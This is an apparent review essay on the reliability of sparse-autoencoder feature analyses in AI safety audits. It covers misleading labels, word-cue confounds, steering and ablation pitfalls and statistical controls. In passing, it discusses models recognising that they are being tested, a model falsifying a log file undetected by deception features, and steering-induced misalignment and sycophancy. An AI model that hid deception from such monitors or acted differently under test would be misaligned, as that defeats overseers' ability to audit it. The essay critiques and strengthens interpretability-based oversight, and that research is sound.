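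To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was a top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Both also found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets for directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues had picked at random, so by this test a neuron was no more meaningful than an arbitrary direction.

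Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction within a collection tend to be neighbors, and so to resemble one another. People are also quick to see patterns. In another 11 of the 29 random sets, one of the two annotators found a pattern, so at least one annotator saw a pattern in just over half of the random sets.

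The result doesn't carry over fully to SAE features, because they are inactive on most texts and researchers can test them on more than their ten strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues also labeled features from an SAE with random, untrained weights. These labels had a median detection score of 0.54, barely above the 0.51 for randomly assigned labels, while labels for trained SAEs scored about 0.75. It is easy to find a pattern in ten strong examples, but when a feature means nothing, it is much harder to write a label that also predicts its weaker activations. The warning about using a single collection of texts still applies, because a label usually comes from general web text while the ranking comes from a developer's own test prompts.

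### Labels from the strongest firings and from the whole range

If the strongest firings are unrepresentative, one remedy is to show the labeler weaker ones too. EleutherAI tried this in 2024, and Paulo and colleagues tested it on more than 500 features. They scored each label on 100 snippets where the feature fired, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and on 100 where it didn't. Labels written from only the strongest examples were better at ruling out snippets where the feature didn't fire, but they missed more of the weaker firings, and their average overall score was lower.

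For one feature, a label based on only the strongest examples described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect other things. A label based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. It scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the first label. The feature apparently responds largely to a string of letters, which was not clear from the strongest examples alone.

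For another feature, labeling from the strongest examples worked better. It produced a label about food and eating, with frequent mentions of leftovers, which scored 0.89. When the labeler was shown examples from the whole range, it wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, close to guessing. Wider sampling is still the better default, but it can hide a pattern that is clear in the strongest examples. Since labels are easy to produce, researchers could write both kinds for each top-ranked feature and keep the one that better predicts new firings.

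A label can score high by getting the topic only roughly right, because the snippets on which the feature doesn't fire are usually chosen at random. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random snippet is nearly always about something else. EleutherAI also tried a harder test, in which a language model reads only the label and writes ten new texts that should make the feature fire. For a significant fraction of 300 labels, the texts didn't make it fire. EleutherAI notes that this may be partly due to the model writing the texts, and that the labels may leave out necessary context.

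### When a few inserted words are enough

Labels for abstract concepts carry an extra risk, because the feature may detect only the words that tend to accompany the concept. A model that reasons step by step writes "wait", "but" and "let" far more often than an encyclopedia does, so a feature that only detects "wait" would separate reasoning from ordinary text very well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how often supposed reasoning features only detect such words.

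They begin with a reason to expect the problem. In their simplified model, the activation on a reasoning text has two parts. One is a verbal cue, which always lies along the same direction. The other is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, and it spreads over many directions. Suppose that both parts have length 3 and that the varied part has 0.3 along each of 100 directions, since 100 × 0.3² = 3². Suppose also that the dictionary has exactly one feature for each direction and that λ, the weight of the activity penalty, is 1. The best strength for a feature is then the true value minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative:

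cue: 3 − 0.5 = 2.5

each of the 100 other directions: 0.3 − 0.5 < 0, so the strength is 0

The cue remains almost intact, but the rest disappears even though it was just as large as the cue. Ma and colleagues use this only to motivate their experiments. In real SAE training, the directions are also learned, and some of them might capture more of the reasoning.

Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts. They ranked features by the standardized difference in peak activation between the two sets, much as model diffing ranks them by the difference between two snapshots, and kept the top 100 as candidates. They repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each candidate, they found the words that activated it most within the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They put the words at the start,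 scattered them, or included the words that usually come just before them. If a feature detects reasoning, these insertions should have little effect on its activation.

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded, depending on the combination. These figures include responses as weak as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 main combinations, between 23% and 66% of the candidates had a large response, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, with an average of 44%. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by the word-insertion method that had the strongest effect, which raises the counts somewhat.

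In those 14 combinations, 364 candidate features did not respond to inserted words, and Ma and colleagues examined 248 of them further. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, generated a hypothesis about what each feature detects, then had up to ten rounds to separate the feature from reasoning. It wrote texts without reasoning that were meant to make the feature fire at more than half its peak strength. It also paraphrased reasoning on which the feature had fired strongly, trying to keep the meaning but bring the activation below 5% of the peak. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of phrases like "We are given".

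That zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels of any kind would hold up under such a search. A persistent search can probably find exceptions to most labels, and finding a few doesn't show how common they are in ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also set a strict standard, under which a genuine reasoning feature must not activate on reasoning-like phrases and must still activate on reasoning written in any style. They say their results don't rule out features that combine wording with reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features.

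If a feature labeled "careful reasoning" becomes more active after training, the model may be reasoning more carefully, or it may just be writing "wait" more often. An auditor can test this by inserting "wait" into a few hundred ordinary texts and checking whether the word alone activates the feature.

### Firing on coffins, and failing to fire

Labels for simple things can fail in the same way. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied public dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B whose labels were written by a language model. One feature, labeled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the letters "coff". A feature for Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired on a photographer's exposure settings. A feature for drinks, "particularly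 wine and coffee", did not fire on the word "coffee" alone but did fire on "cup of poison".

An automatic score would barely drop if a feature labeled "coffee" also fired on coffins. Suppose that 96 of 100 snippets where the feature fires mention coffee and four mention coffins, and that 100 random snippets mention neither. A scorer that uses the label to predict where the feature fires would get 196 of the 200 right, or 98%. In stories about funerals, the same label would be wrong nearly every time the feature fired.

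Ronge and colleagues also took five coffee-related features from a single layer and chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. After they put the features on a common scale, the feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five cases. They also found a feature labeled "climate change" that fires on about 97% of all tokens. Such a feature could easily reach the top of a list sorted by raw change.

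These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often labels fail. Some labels held up well. A feature labeled as regret, mourning and sadness fired on the right words, and another coffee feature fired on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese. A reader of a ranked list can't tell from a label's wording whether it is accurate.

A feature can also fail to fire on text that fits its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those that activate it. To measure it, they gave a language model 15 snippets on which a feature had fired, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many made the feature fire. They used no labels, so that a bad label couldn't make a good feature look unreliable.

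In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, most features did well when tested on new texts that imitated their real examples. But of the 1,347 tested features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations explain few of these failures. In a blind comparison, human raters judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

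The 6% applies to a favorable selection of features. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. At this dictionary size, the two filters removed 79% of all features, including the rare ones that an auditor may care about most. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o is about twice as large as that, though nobody has shown that the trend continues there.

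Feature absorption is one known reason a feature can miss part of its own subject. If a dictionary has features for both mathematics and algebra, the sparsity penalty favors firing only the algebra feature on algebra texts, so the mathematics feature does not fire on them. Such gaps matter especially when researchers report that a concept did *not* rise, as Anthropic did for deception in Sonnet 4.5. A deception feature might fire reliably on lies in novels but not when a model falsifies a log file. The ranking would then show no rise even if the model deceived people more.

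### From "fake or suspicious content" to "evaluation awareness"

Labels also tend to grow stronger as people restate them. Anthropic treated the rise of "Fake or suspicious content" as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 had become better at recognizing tests. The news publication Transformer went further. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this feature and the one for AI safety grew stronger during training, and restates this as the model apparently learning to recognize when it was being set up. The same observation can take at least four forms:

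1. A feature that fires on false statements and invented terms fired more strongly on these prompts after training.
2. The model represents the prompts as fake or suspicious.
3. The model suspects that someone is testing it.
4. The model knows that someone is testing it.

Only the first is a measurement. The second adds a claim about what the firings mean on these particular prompts, the third adds a belief about the situation, and the fourth adds that the belief is correct and settled. The headline doesn't depend on the features alone, since the model often wrote that it suspected a test. But the ranking by itself fits several other explanations of the firings. The table lists five and, for each, a text that should make the feature fire if that explanation is right. Anthropic has not run these suggested experiments.

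| What the feature may be responding to | A text that would help to tell |
|---|---|
| Wrongdoing within the story, such as fraud or falsified records | A genuine news report of a fraud trial |
| Invented names, companies and products | A chapter of a novel about an honest business |
| A suspicious character or instruction | A real phishing email |
| The style of machine-written prompts | A machine-written prompt for a harmless task |
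| Being in a test | A plainly announced exam with questions about real facts |

The name "Fake or suspicious content" fits most of these rows. The words that the feature promotes, such as "fraud", fit the first row at least as well as the last. Anthropic's steering experiments support the last row, because steering against the feature made the model mention tests less often. But if the model could no longer detect invented company names, it would also lose one sign of a test, so the result doesn't distinguish the second row from the last. Several rows could also be true together, since the model may infer that it is in a test because the names look invented.

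### Labels as hypotheses

Defenders of the practice reply that a label is only a hypothesis. Ronge and colleagues trace this view to a 2024 paper by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, and Ma and colleagues give similar advice about features that researchers pick by comparing two kinds of text. The reply is good when researchers go on to test the hypothesis, as OpenAI did when it checked its toxic persona feature against 30,000 prompts. It is weaker as a defense of a published top-ten list, because readers can't tell which labels have survived such a test and which are a language model's first guess.

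Another fair defense of the argument about Sonnet 4.5 is that it never depended on one label. Several related features rose together, which is better evidence than a single rise. Suppose each of four labels has a 30% chance of being badly wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. But labels often go wrong for a shared reason. The same labeler may have misread the same kind of web page four times, or one broad feature may have split into four that respond to the same stock phrase. If the four labels are always right or wrong together, the chance that all are wrong remains 30%.

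When several labels agree, they support only what they have in common. "Fake or suspicious content", "Machine-generated text" and "Fictional content and entities" all suggest that somebody made the text up. Together, they make it less likely that the first feature rose merely because the scenarios involve fraud. They also support the conclusion that, after training, the model responded more strongly to signs that the scenarios were artificial. But a model could do that without concluding that anyone was testing it, and none of the three labels is about testing. "Rationalism and AI safety" comes closer, since people who write about AI safety often describe scenarios in which an AI has a chance to misbehave, but it made the top ten on only two of the four misalignment tests.

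## From correlation to cause

Suppose a feature really does represent suspicion, its activation rose during training, and the model also became better behaved. The rise in activation may have caused the better behavior, or the two changes may only have happened together. Researchers can't tell which from a ranking by activation change, because they calculate it without changing anything inside the model.

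### How a feature can rise without causing anything

In the earlier bank example, the assistant refused more investment questions after training. If the researchers average activations over the assistant's answers, the average for an apology feature will probably rise, because refusals often begin with "I'm sorry". But the feature fires only once the assistant has started to refuse, so the refusals cause the rise.

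Measuring activations on the questions alone avoids this problem but not others. If the training answers were both more cautious and more formal, features for caution and formality would rise together, even if only one of them affected refusals. A model may also store information that it doesn't use. Guo and colleagues give a minimal example with two activations that are always equal and an output that depends only on the second. The first activation predicts the output perfectly on every text, but changing it doesn't affect the output.

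Observational evidence, such as correlations and activation changes, comes from watching a model run normally. Interventional evidence comes from changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output.

### What each intervention tests

Steering tests whether adding a feature's direction can change the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depended on the feature's contribution on these texts. Adding the direction of a feature that never fires on investment questions might still make the assistant refuse all of them, even though ablating the feature would change nothing. Attribution only estimates the effect of a small intervention, but it covers every feature with one gradient calculation per text.

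A feature's effect on the output can also differ from what makes it fire. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov measured both in two Gemma models. One feature fired strongly on the word "primary", but steering with it never produced sensible text about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if continuing a sentence that ended in "primary". Another feature promoted the word "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Yet none of the tokens that activated this feature most were among the words it promoted most.

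Features that scored high on both measures were rare. Features in early layers mostly tracked the input, those in late layers mostly affected the output, and those in the middle scored low on both. OpenAI and Templeton et al. both took their dictionaries from the middle of the model. However, the scores are based only on the individual words that a feature promotes, so a middle-layer feature with a broad effect on behaviour could score low and still matter.

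Dictionaries with better labels are only slightly better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries and ranked them by the quality of their labels and by how well their features steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, so in a random pair of dictionaries, the one with better labels also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

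### What activations alone leave open

Guo and colleagues prove that observational evidence generally can't determine what an intervention will do. They define the attribution of an intervention as

α = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

Here H is the model's activations on a prompt, F is an output, such as the log-probability of an answer, and Δ(H) is the intervention's edit to the activations. The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation. If an edit adds 0.5 to the first of two activations and the gradient is (2, −1), the estimated change in the output is 0.5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 1.

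The proof relies on the fact that ordinary prompts reveal how the output varies only in the directions in which their activations vary. Suppose that three prompts have activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and that the outputs are 1, 2 and 3. At least three formulas for the output fit these observations exactly:

F = x₁, F = x₁ + 5x₂, F = x₁ − 5x₂

Steering by (0.6, 0.8) would change the output by 0.6 under the first formula, 4.6 under the second and −3.4 under the third, so the observations don't determine the effect's size or sign. More prompts whose second coordinate is zero wouldn't help. Neither would a correlation, a rank test or a difference in averages, because they all use the same observations.

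This situation is common in practice. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and each group used for testing had at most eleven prompts. The activations in a group therefore varied in at most ten directions, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In the median case, nearly all of a steering edit lay outside those directions.

The theorem applies only to what activations and outputs can establish by themselves. Researchers who have the model can also calculate its gradients, which supply the missing information. Ranking features by their activations may still be a good way to find candidates, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

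### How well gradients predict an intervention

Guo and colleagues tested their gradient predictions by ablating features one at a time in four models. When ablation changed the output, the gradients had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from a linear probe were right in only 17–35%.

The probe scores worse than a coin toss partly because it reads only the last token. It predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues count that prediction as wrong. When probes read averages over the whole prompt instead, few predictions were zero, but the sign still disagreed with the attribution in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average. Before-and-after lists rank features by activation change instead of using a probe, so these percentages don't carry over to them.

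In the earlier "Turkish" example, which Guo and colleagues chose after the fact, ablating the 23rd-ranked feature had a much larger effect on the output than ablating the first. Ablating the first-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much, but in a direction that had little effect on the output. The gradients predicted changes in standardised log-probability of 0.012 for the first-ranked feature and 0.224 for the 23rd, close to the actual 0.015 and 0.201.

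Gradient predictions become less reliable as interventions get larger. Guo and colleagues checked whether the feature with the highest attribution also had the largest steering effect per unit of strength in 28 combinations of model and task. It did in all 28 at a small strength, in 16 when they steered by each feature's maximum activation, and in 5 at five times that maximum. Random picks would average about 3. Removing several features at once can also make the predictions wrong. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the gradients predicted that ablating either of two sets of ten features would make "Italian" more likely, but both ablations made it less likely.

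Attribution also does not clearly outperform every observational method. It beat correlation, rank tests and probe coefficients in all 28 combinations that Guo and colleagues compared. It beat a method that allows for the dependence between features in 23 of them, but the average difference was too uncertain to rule out chance.

### Why OpenAI moved to attribution

Two members of the OpenAI team behind the toxic persona study later changed how they selected features. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing give two reasons. The features whose activation changes most do not necessarily cause the behaviour, so a shortlist based on activation change may omit the most important ones. Comparing activations in this way also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

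Their new method needs one model that sometimes misbehaves. They sample a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt, then estimate how much each feature's direction contributed to each answer. For a token of the prompt, the estimate is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The vector a is the activation on that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The vector g is the gradient of the log-loss, which is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. Suppose moving one unit along d lowers the log-loss of the bad answer by 0.2, and the activation measures 5 along d, compared with an average of 1. Then δ = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so resetting this direction to its average would raise the log-loss by an estimated 0.8. If δ for the good answer is 0.1, the difference is 0.7. A feature that only helps the model write English would support both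 answers about equally, so its difference would be close to zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the differences over tokens and pairs of answers, and rank the features by the result.

One experiment used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to study a model that had learned to give wrong health advice. It compared steering with the 100 features that ranked highest by attribution to steering with the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in an experiment that used 148 pairs to study a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed a simulated user's beliefs.

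The same feature topped the attribution list in both cases. Steering an aligned model with it increased misalignment by 53% in one experiment and inappropriate endorsement by 40% in the other, more than any other feature in either pair of lists. GPT-5 described the feature's strongest examples in web text as long political argument, but described the text the model produced under steering as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. A label based only on the strongest examples would have given little warning of either problem.

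The comparison is good evidence that attribution produces a better shortlist of features than activation differences do when researchers can already identify the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, which changes many behaviours at once, but they didn't test this. Attribution needs examples of the misbehaviour, while an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong can still rank features by activation change.

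The estimate also has technical limits. For simplicity, it measures the activation along a feature's direction and ignores whether the SAE feature fires. Because directions overlap, it can attribute one feature's effect to another feature that is inactive. The gradient can also miss a large effect where the output has levelled off. Suppose the probability of refusing follows an S-shaped logistic curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and one feature supplies all of x = 6. The model then refuses with probability 0.998. Removing the feature would lower this to 0.5, but the curve is so flat at 6 that the gradient predicts a drop of only about 0.015.

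### Ablating the features that rank highest

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often features chosen by their activations have the specific effect those activations suggest. The team trained dictionaries on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They assigned each feature a concept, the next token most over-represented when the feature fired. This over-representation, or enrichment, is 100 if "send" is one token in 10,000 overall but one in 100 directly after the feature fires.

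The team selected the 150 most enriched features from each layer, 600 in all. They used one part of the texts to train the dictionaries, another to choose features and assign concepts, and a third for ablation. A feature passed if ablating it made the model worse at predicting its own token, and worse by clearly more than at predicting other tokens:

S = (extra loss on the feature's token − extra loss elsewhere) / standard error > 1.96

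For comparison, they ablated up to three other features from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly as the selected feature but had different concepts. They tested these matched controls on the selected feature's token. Of the selected features, 405 had both enough test data and a control.

| Model and layer | Selected features that passed (%) | Matched controls that passed (%) | Gradient directions that passed (%) |
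|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24 | 0 | 79 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54 | 0 | 100 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42 | 2 | 7 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58 | 0 | 55 |
| All four | 45 | 0.5 | – |

Defenders of selecting features by their activations can point out that 45% of enriched features had the specific effect, compared with 0.5% of equally active controls. The control figure is low partly because the team used the majority result among each feature's controls, but it was still only 2% with a single control per feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports a similar result for groups of features linked to tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Ablating the selected groups lowered accuracy more than ablating equally active random groups did in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary type.

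Critics can point out that 55% of the selected features failed the test, which used new data. The concepts were single tokens, which are much easier to define and test than "suspicious content". Keeping only the ten most enriched features raised the pass rate only from 45% to 55%.

Both readings are right, but a feature that fails this test may still have an effect. In a second test, the team activated each feature where it was normally inactive, and 65% of the features made their token more likely. In total, 70% of the features passed at least one of the two tests. But the second test had no matched controls, so it isn't clear how many ordinary features would have passed it.

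The last column of the table shows how well the ablation test detects effects that should exist. For each token, the team used gradients to construct a direction that should influence its prediction, then ablated that direction. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these effects, and 40% of the selected features passed. Correcting for the 10% of effects it missed would raise the share of features that pass to about 44%. The true share may be higher, because a typical feature's effect is probably harder to detect than a constructed direction's. In Pythia-410M, ablating the constructed directions often harmed other tokens more than the intended one, so they can't validate the test for that model.

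The 45% also leaves out 191 features whose token was too rare in the test texts. Counting them as failures would lower the figure to 31%. A single article supplied 118 of the 191, almost a fifth of the 600 highest-ranked features. All 118 had the same token, the "send" in "Townsend", and every occurrence of it in the texts used for selection came from that article.

The team set its analysis plan in advance but changed several parts after a first run in which 46% of selected features and 7% of controls passed. The share of selected features that passed barely changed afterward, so the revisions matter more for the controls.

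### When removing a cause has no visible effect

Ablation can miss a cause if the model has another way to produce the same behaviour. If either of two features is enough to trigger a refusal, the model still refuses when only one is ablated, so researchers have to ablate both to see that they matter. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that some normally inactive parts of a model take over when researchers remove another part.

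*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows that well-chosen features can have real, specific effects and still contribute little to a model's accuracy. The experiments used sentences that GPT-2 should complete with one of two names. Ablating a feature tied to a name reduced the model's preference for that name by an average of 0.67 logits when it was the right answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. But ablating 15 such features together lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98.4%.

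*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that three features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, could stand in for one another. The features were related to philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder. Suppressing any one of them by steering at a given strength left the model's recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three at that strength produced sentences with placeholders where the ingredients and tools should have been.

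Suppressing the three features together distorted the activations more than suppressing any one of them, which might have explained the damage. But random directions that distorted the activations as much produced such placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 answers, compared with 7 of 72 when the three features were suppressed. An auditor who had tested the features one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered for recipes.

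### What steering shows, and what it can create

Steering can produce a behaviour by a route that the model never takes by itself. Makelov and colleagues describe how this can happen when researchers replace the part of an activation along one direction with its value from another text. Let an activation have two numbers. The first records a concept, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second, but it is always zero. Text A gives (1, 0) and text B gives (−1, 0). Now take text B's activation and replace only its component along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 with the value from text A. The component rises from −1/√2 to 1/√2, so the activation becomes

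(−1, 0) + √2 · v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, and the output changes as though the model used information about the concept along v. In normal use, however, nothing that varies with the concept reaches the output here.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions push activations away from those the model normally produces. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Wu and colleagues have disputed how often examples like Makelov's arise in practice, and there is still no reliable way to tell harmless cases from misleading ones. Makelov and colleagues consider interventions on the residual stream less prone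 to the illusion, which would make it less of a concern for the published safety analyses, since they mostly intervene there.

Steering along one feature also shifts its neighbours, the features with similar directions. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) explains that if two directions have a cosine similarity of c, steering along one at strength α shifts the other by about αc. At strength 10, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.3 shifts by about 3. A feature may therefore steer strongly because it shifts many neighbours that together promote the same behaviour.

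The effect of steering can even reverse with strength, so a test at one strength can show only part of it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a model at a range of strengths along the feature labelled as an AI's disclaimer about itself. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a moderate strength, it tended to adopt the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared.

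Tuning the strength to maximise the effect also inflates the measured effect. Suppose a feature has no effect and researchers try six strengths, measuring the effect at each with an independent random error of 2 percentage points. The largest of the six results will average about 2.5 points above zero. Anthropic and OpenAI both tuned strengths this way, but this inflation is too small to explain the largest effects they reported. Wang, Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the strength on five instructions and measuring the effect on five others. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation instead because ablation has no strength to tune.

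Strong steering can also degrade a model in ways that the usual checks miss. Researchers often exclude answers that are very short or get stuck in a loop. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where answers passed such checks even though vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of normal. If a damaged model stops refusing a request, the damage may be the cause, and the steered feature may have nothing to do with refusal.

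### How many random controls are enough

Random controls show how often steering has an effect when nobody has selected the feature, and the rate depends on what counts as an effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how a chat model represents its assistant persona, tested 50 random directions in each of three layers, and 36, 30 and 20 of them passed the same steering test as the real features. Most of these effects were vague, however, and no random direction brought out the assistant persona, whereas some real features did. Comparison with random directions can therefore support a specific claim, such as that a feature brings out the assistant persona, even when it gives little support to the claim that the feature changes the output.

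In Anthropic's steering test on Sonnet 4.5, none of ten random features produced a misaligned action. Suppose that a share p of all features would do so. The chance of drawing ten that don't is

(1 − p)¹⁰

If 26% of random features had an effect, the chance that ten randomly chosen controls would all show none is about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten controls without an effect therefore can't rule out that as many as 26% of random features have one. To show that the share is at most 5%, researchers need 59 controls without an effect, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and to show that it is at most 1%, they need 299.

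These numbers are accurate only if the tests detected every control feature that had an effect. Anthropic tested each feature on 100 prompts. A feature that caused misconduct on 1% of such prompts would have a 37% chance of causing none in 100 independent prompts, so the tests could have missed some weak effects.

By luck alone, a single selected feature would have a larger effect than all ten controls about 9% of the time. Lowering that to 5% would take 19 controls, and 1% would take 99. Ten controls can still be useful for comparing groups of features. Suppose seven of 14 selected directions caused misconduct and none of ten random ones did. Randomly dividing these 24 directions into groups of 14 and ten would put all seven in the group of 14 only about 1% of the time. A result that recurs across several selected features therefore needs fewer controls than a claim about one of them, provided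 that the features aren't near-copies of each other.

The controls also need to go through the same selection as the features they check. If 1% of random features could steer a model strongly towards misalignment, a batch of 1,000 would contain about ten such features even if the ranking that produced the batch were no better than chance. OpenAI chose its final ten misalignment features by steering with 1,000 candidates and keeping the strongest. The fairest control for those ten would be the ten strongest from a batch of 1,000 random features, with steering strengths tuned in the same way.

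## From a handful of features to the whole model

Suppose the features in a report have passed every test so far. Their rise was not due to chance, other dictionaries contain much the same features, the labels remain accurate on new texts, and ablation shows that the features influence what the model does. Readers would then know something about perhaps ten features out of a million or more, but most of what they want to conclude is about the rest.

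### What one good example can prove

Claims about a model's features come in four kinds that need very different evidence. The table's examples are about the bank's assistant from earlier, which refused more investment questions after training.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A feature for legal risk rose. | One well-tested feature |
| Typicality | Most of the features that rose are about risk. | A random sample of the features that rose |
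| Share | Features for risk account for most of the new refusals. | Ablating those features together and counting the refusals that remain |
| Absence | No feature for deceiving customers rose. | A search that would have found such a feature |

Templeton and colleagues describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on typing errors in English prose. When they used the feature to steer the model, the model reported an error in code that had none. One such feature is enough to refute the view that features only detect particular words. The example doesn't show how many features are like this one, or that this one covers all coding errors. Templeton and colleagues suspected that many other features represent other kinds of coding error.

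The researchers chose their opening examples for being easy to interpret, and said so. To support a broader claim about typical features, they drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random and scored automatically written labels for both. The features were significantly more interpretable on average, which supports a claim about the average feature but not about every feature.

Claims about how much of a model a few features account for are easiest to get wrong when the features themselves are sound. The four features Anthropic singled out in Sonnet 4.5 predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance, although steering against them had real effects.

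### Drawing features at random

The earlier calculation for random controls also applies to features drawn at random from a dictionary. If a share p of the features are related to deception, the chance that n random draws include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a fraction p of the features in a dictionary are deception features, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n features is about e^(-np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. Researchers who find no deception feature in their sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that such features make up at most about 3/n of the dictionary, or 3% for a sample of 100.

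That limit is useful for common kinds of feature but too loose for rare ones. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 12 million features in use, so 3% of it is 360,000 features. To show that it contained fewer than ten deception features, researchers would have to draw more than 3 million features without finding one. They would also have to rely on the labels to recognize a deception feature when they drew one.

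A top-ten list without a deception feature doesn't give even the 3% limit, because the researchers chose the ten features that rose the most. Every other feature in the dictionary could be about deception and the list would look the same. If the labels are right, the list shows that no deception feature rose by more than the tenth feature did. But if the tenth rose by 0.05, there could still be 200 deception features that each rose by 0.01, and their combined rise of 2 would be 40 times the tenth feature's.

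Sampling features with equal probability would rarely find those 200 either, since 100 draws from a dictionary of 2.1 million would include one of them only about 1% of the time. Researchers could instead make a feature's chance of selection proportional to its rise, so that a feature that rose by 0.2 is twice as likely to be drawn as one that rose by 0.1. Financial auditors do much the same when they sample dollars instead of invoices. If the total rise across the dictionary is 20, the 200 features account for a tenth of it, and 100 draws would almost certainly include some of them. If 100 such draws contained no deception feature, the 3/n rule would limit deception features to about 3% of the total rise, which is closer to what someone auditing the model wants to know than a percentage of features.

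Percentages of features are an unreliable measure because they depend on how many features the dictionary has. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tested whether features specialise in certain roles in a model's attention mechanism, the part that moves information between tokens. For one role, about 54% of features passed in Gemma-2 models but fewer than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. One explanation the paper considers is that the Llama dictionary is larger. If both dictionaries contained the same number of specialised features, the larger one would still have the lower percentage.

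Statisticians call the underlying difficulty the missing-species problem. A biologist who has caught a hundred butterflies wants to know how many species are still uncaught. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that it is easy to mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones, and explains that the rare types in a sample give information about the unseen ones. Efron and Thisted applied this idea to the words Shakespeare knew but never used. In the simplest version, if auditors sort 100 randomly drawn feature labels into themes and 30 themes come up exactly once, then about 30% of the features in the dictionary probably belong to themes the auditors haven't seen.

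### Concepts the dictionary never learned

Someone who read every label in a feature dictionary would still learn only about the features it contains. Coverage, the share of a model's behaviour or computation that the reported features account for, can be low even when every feature is good.

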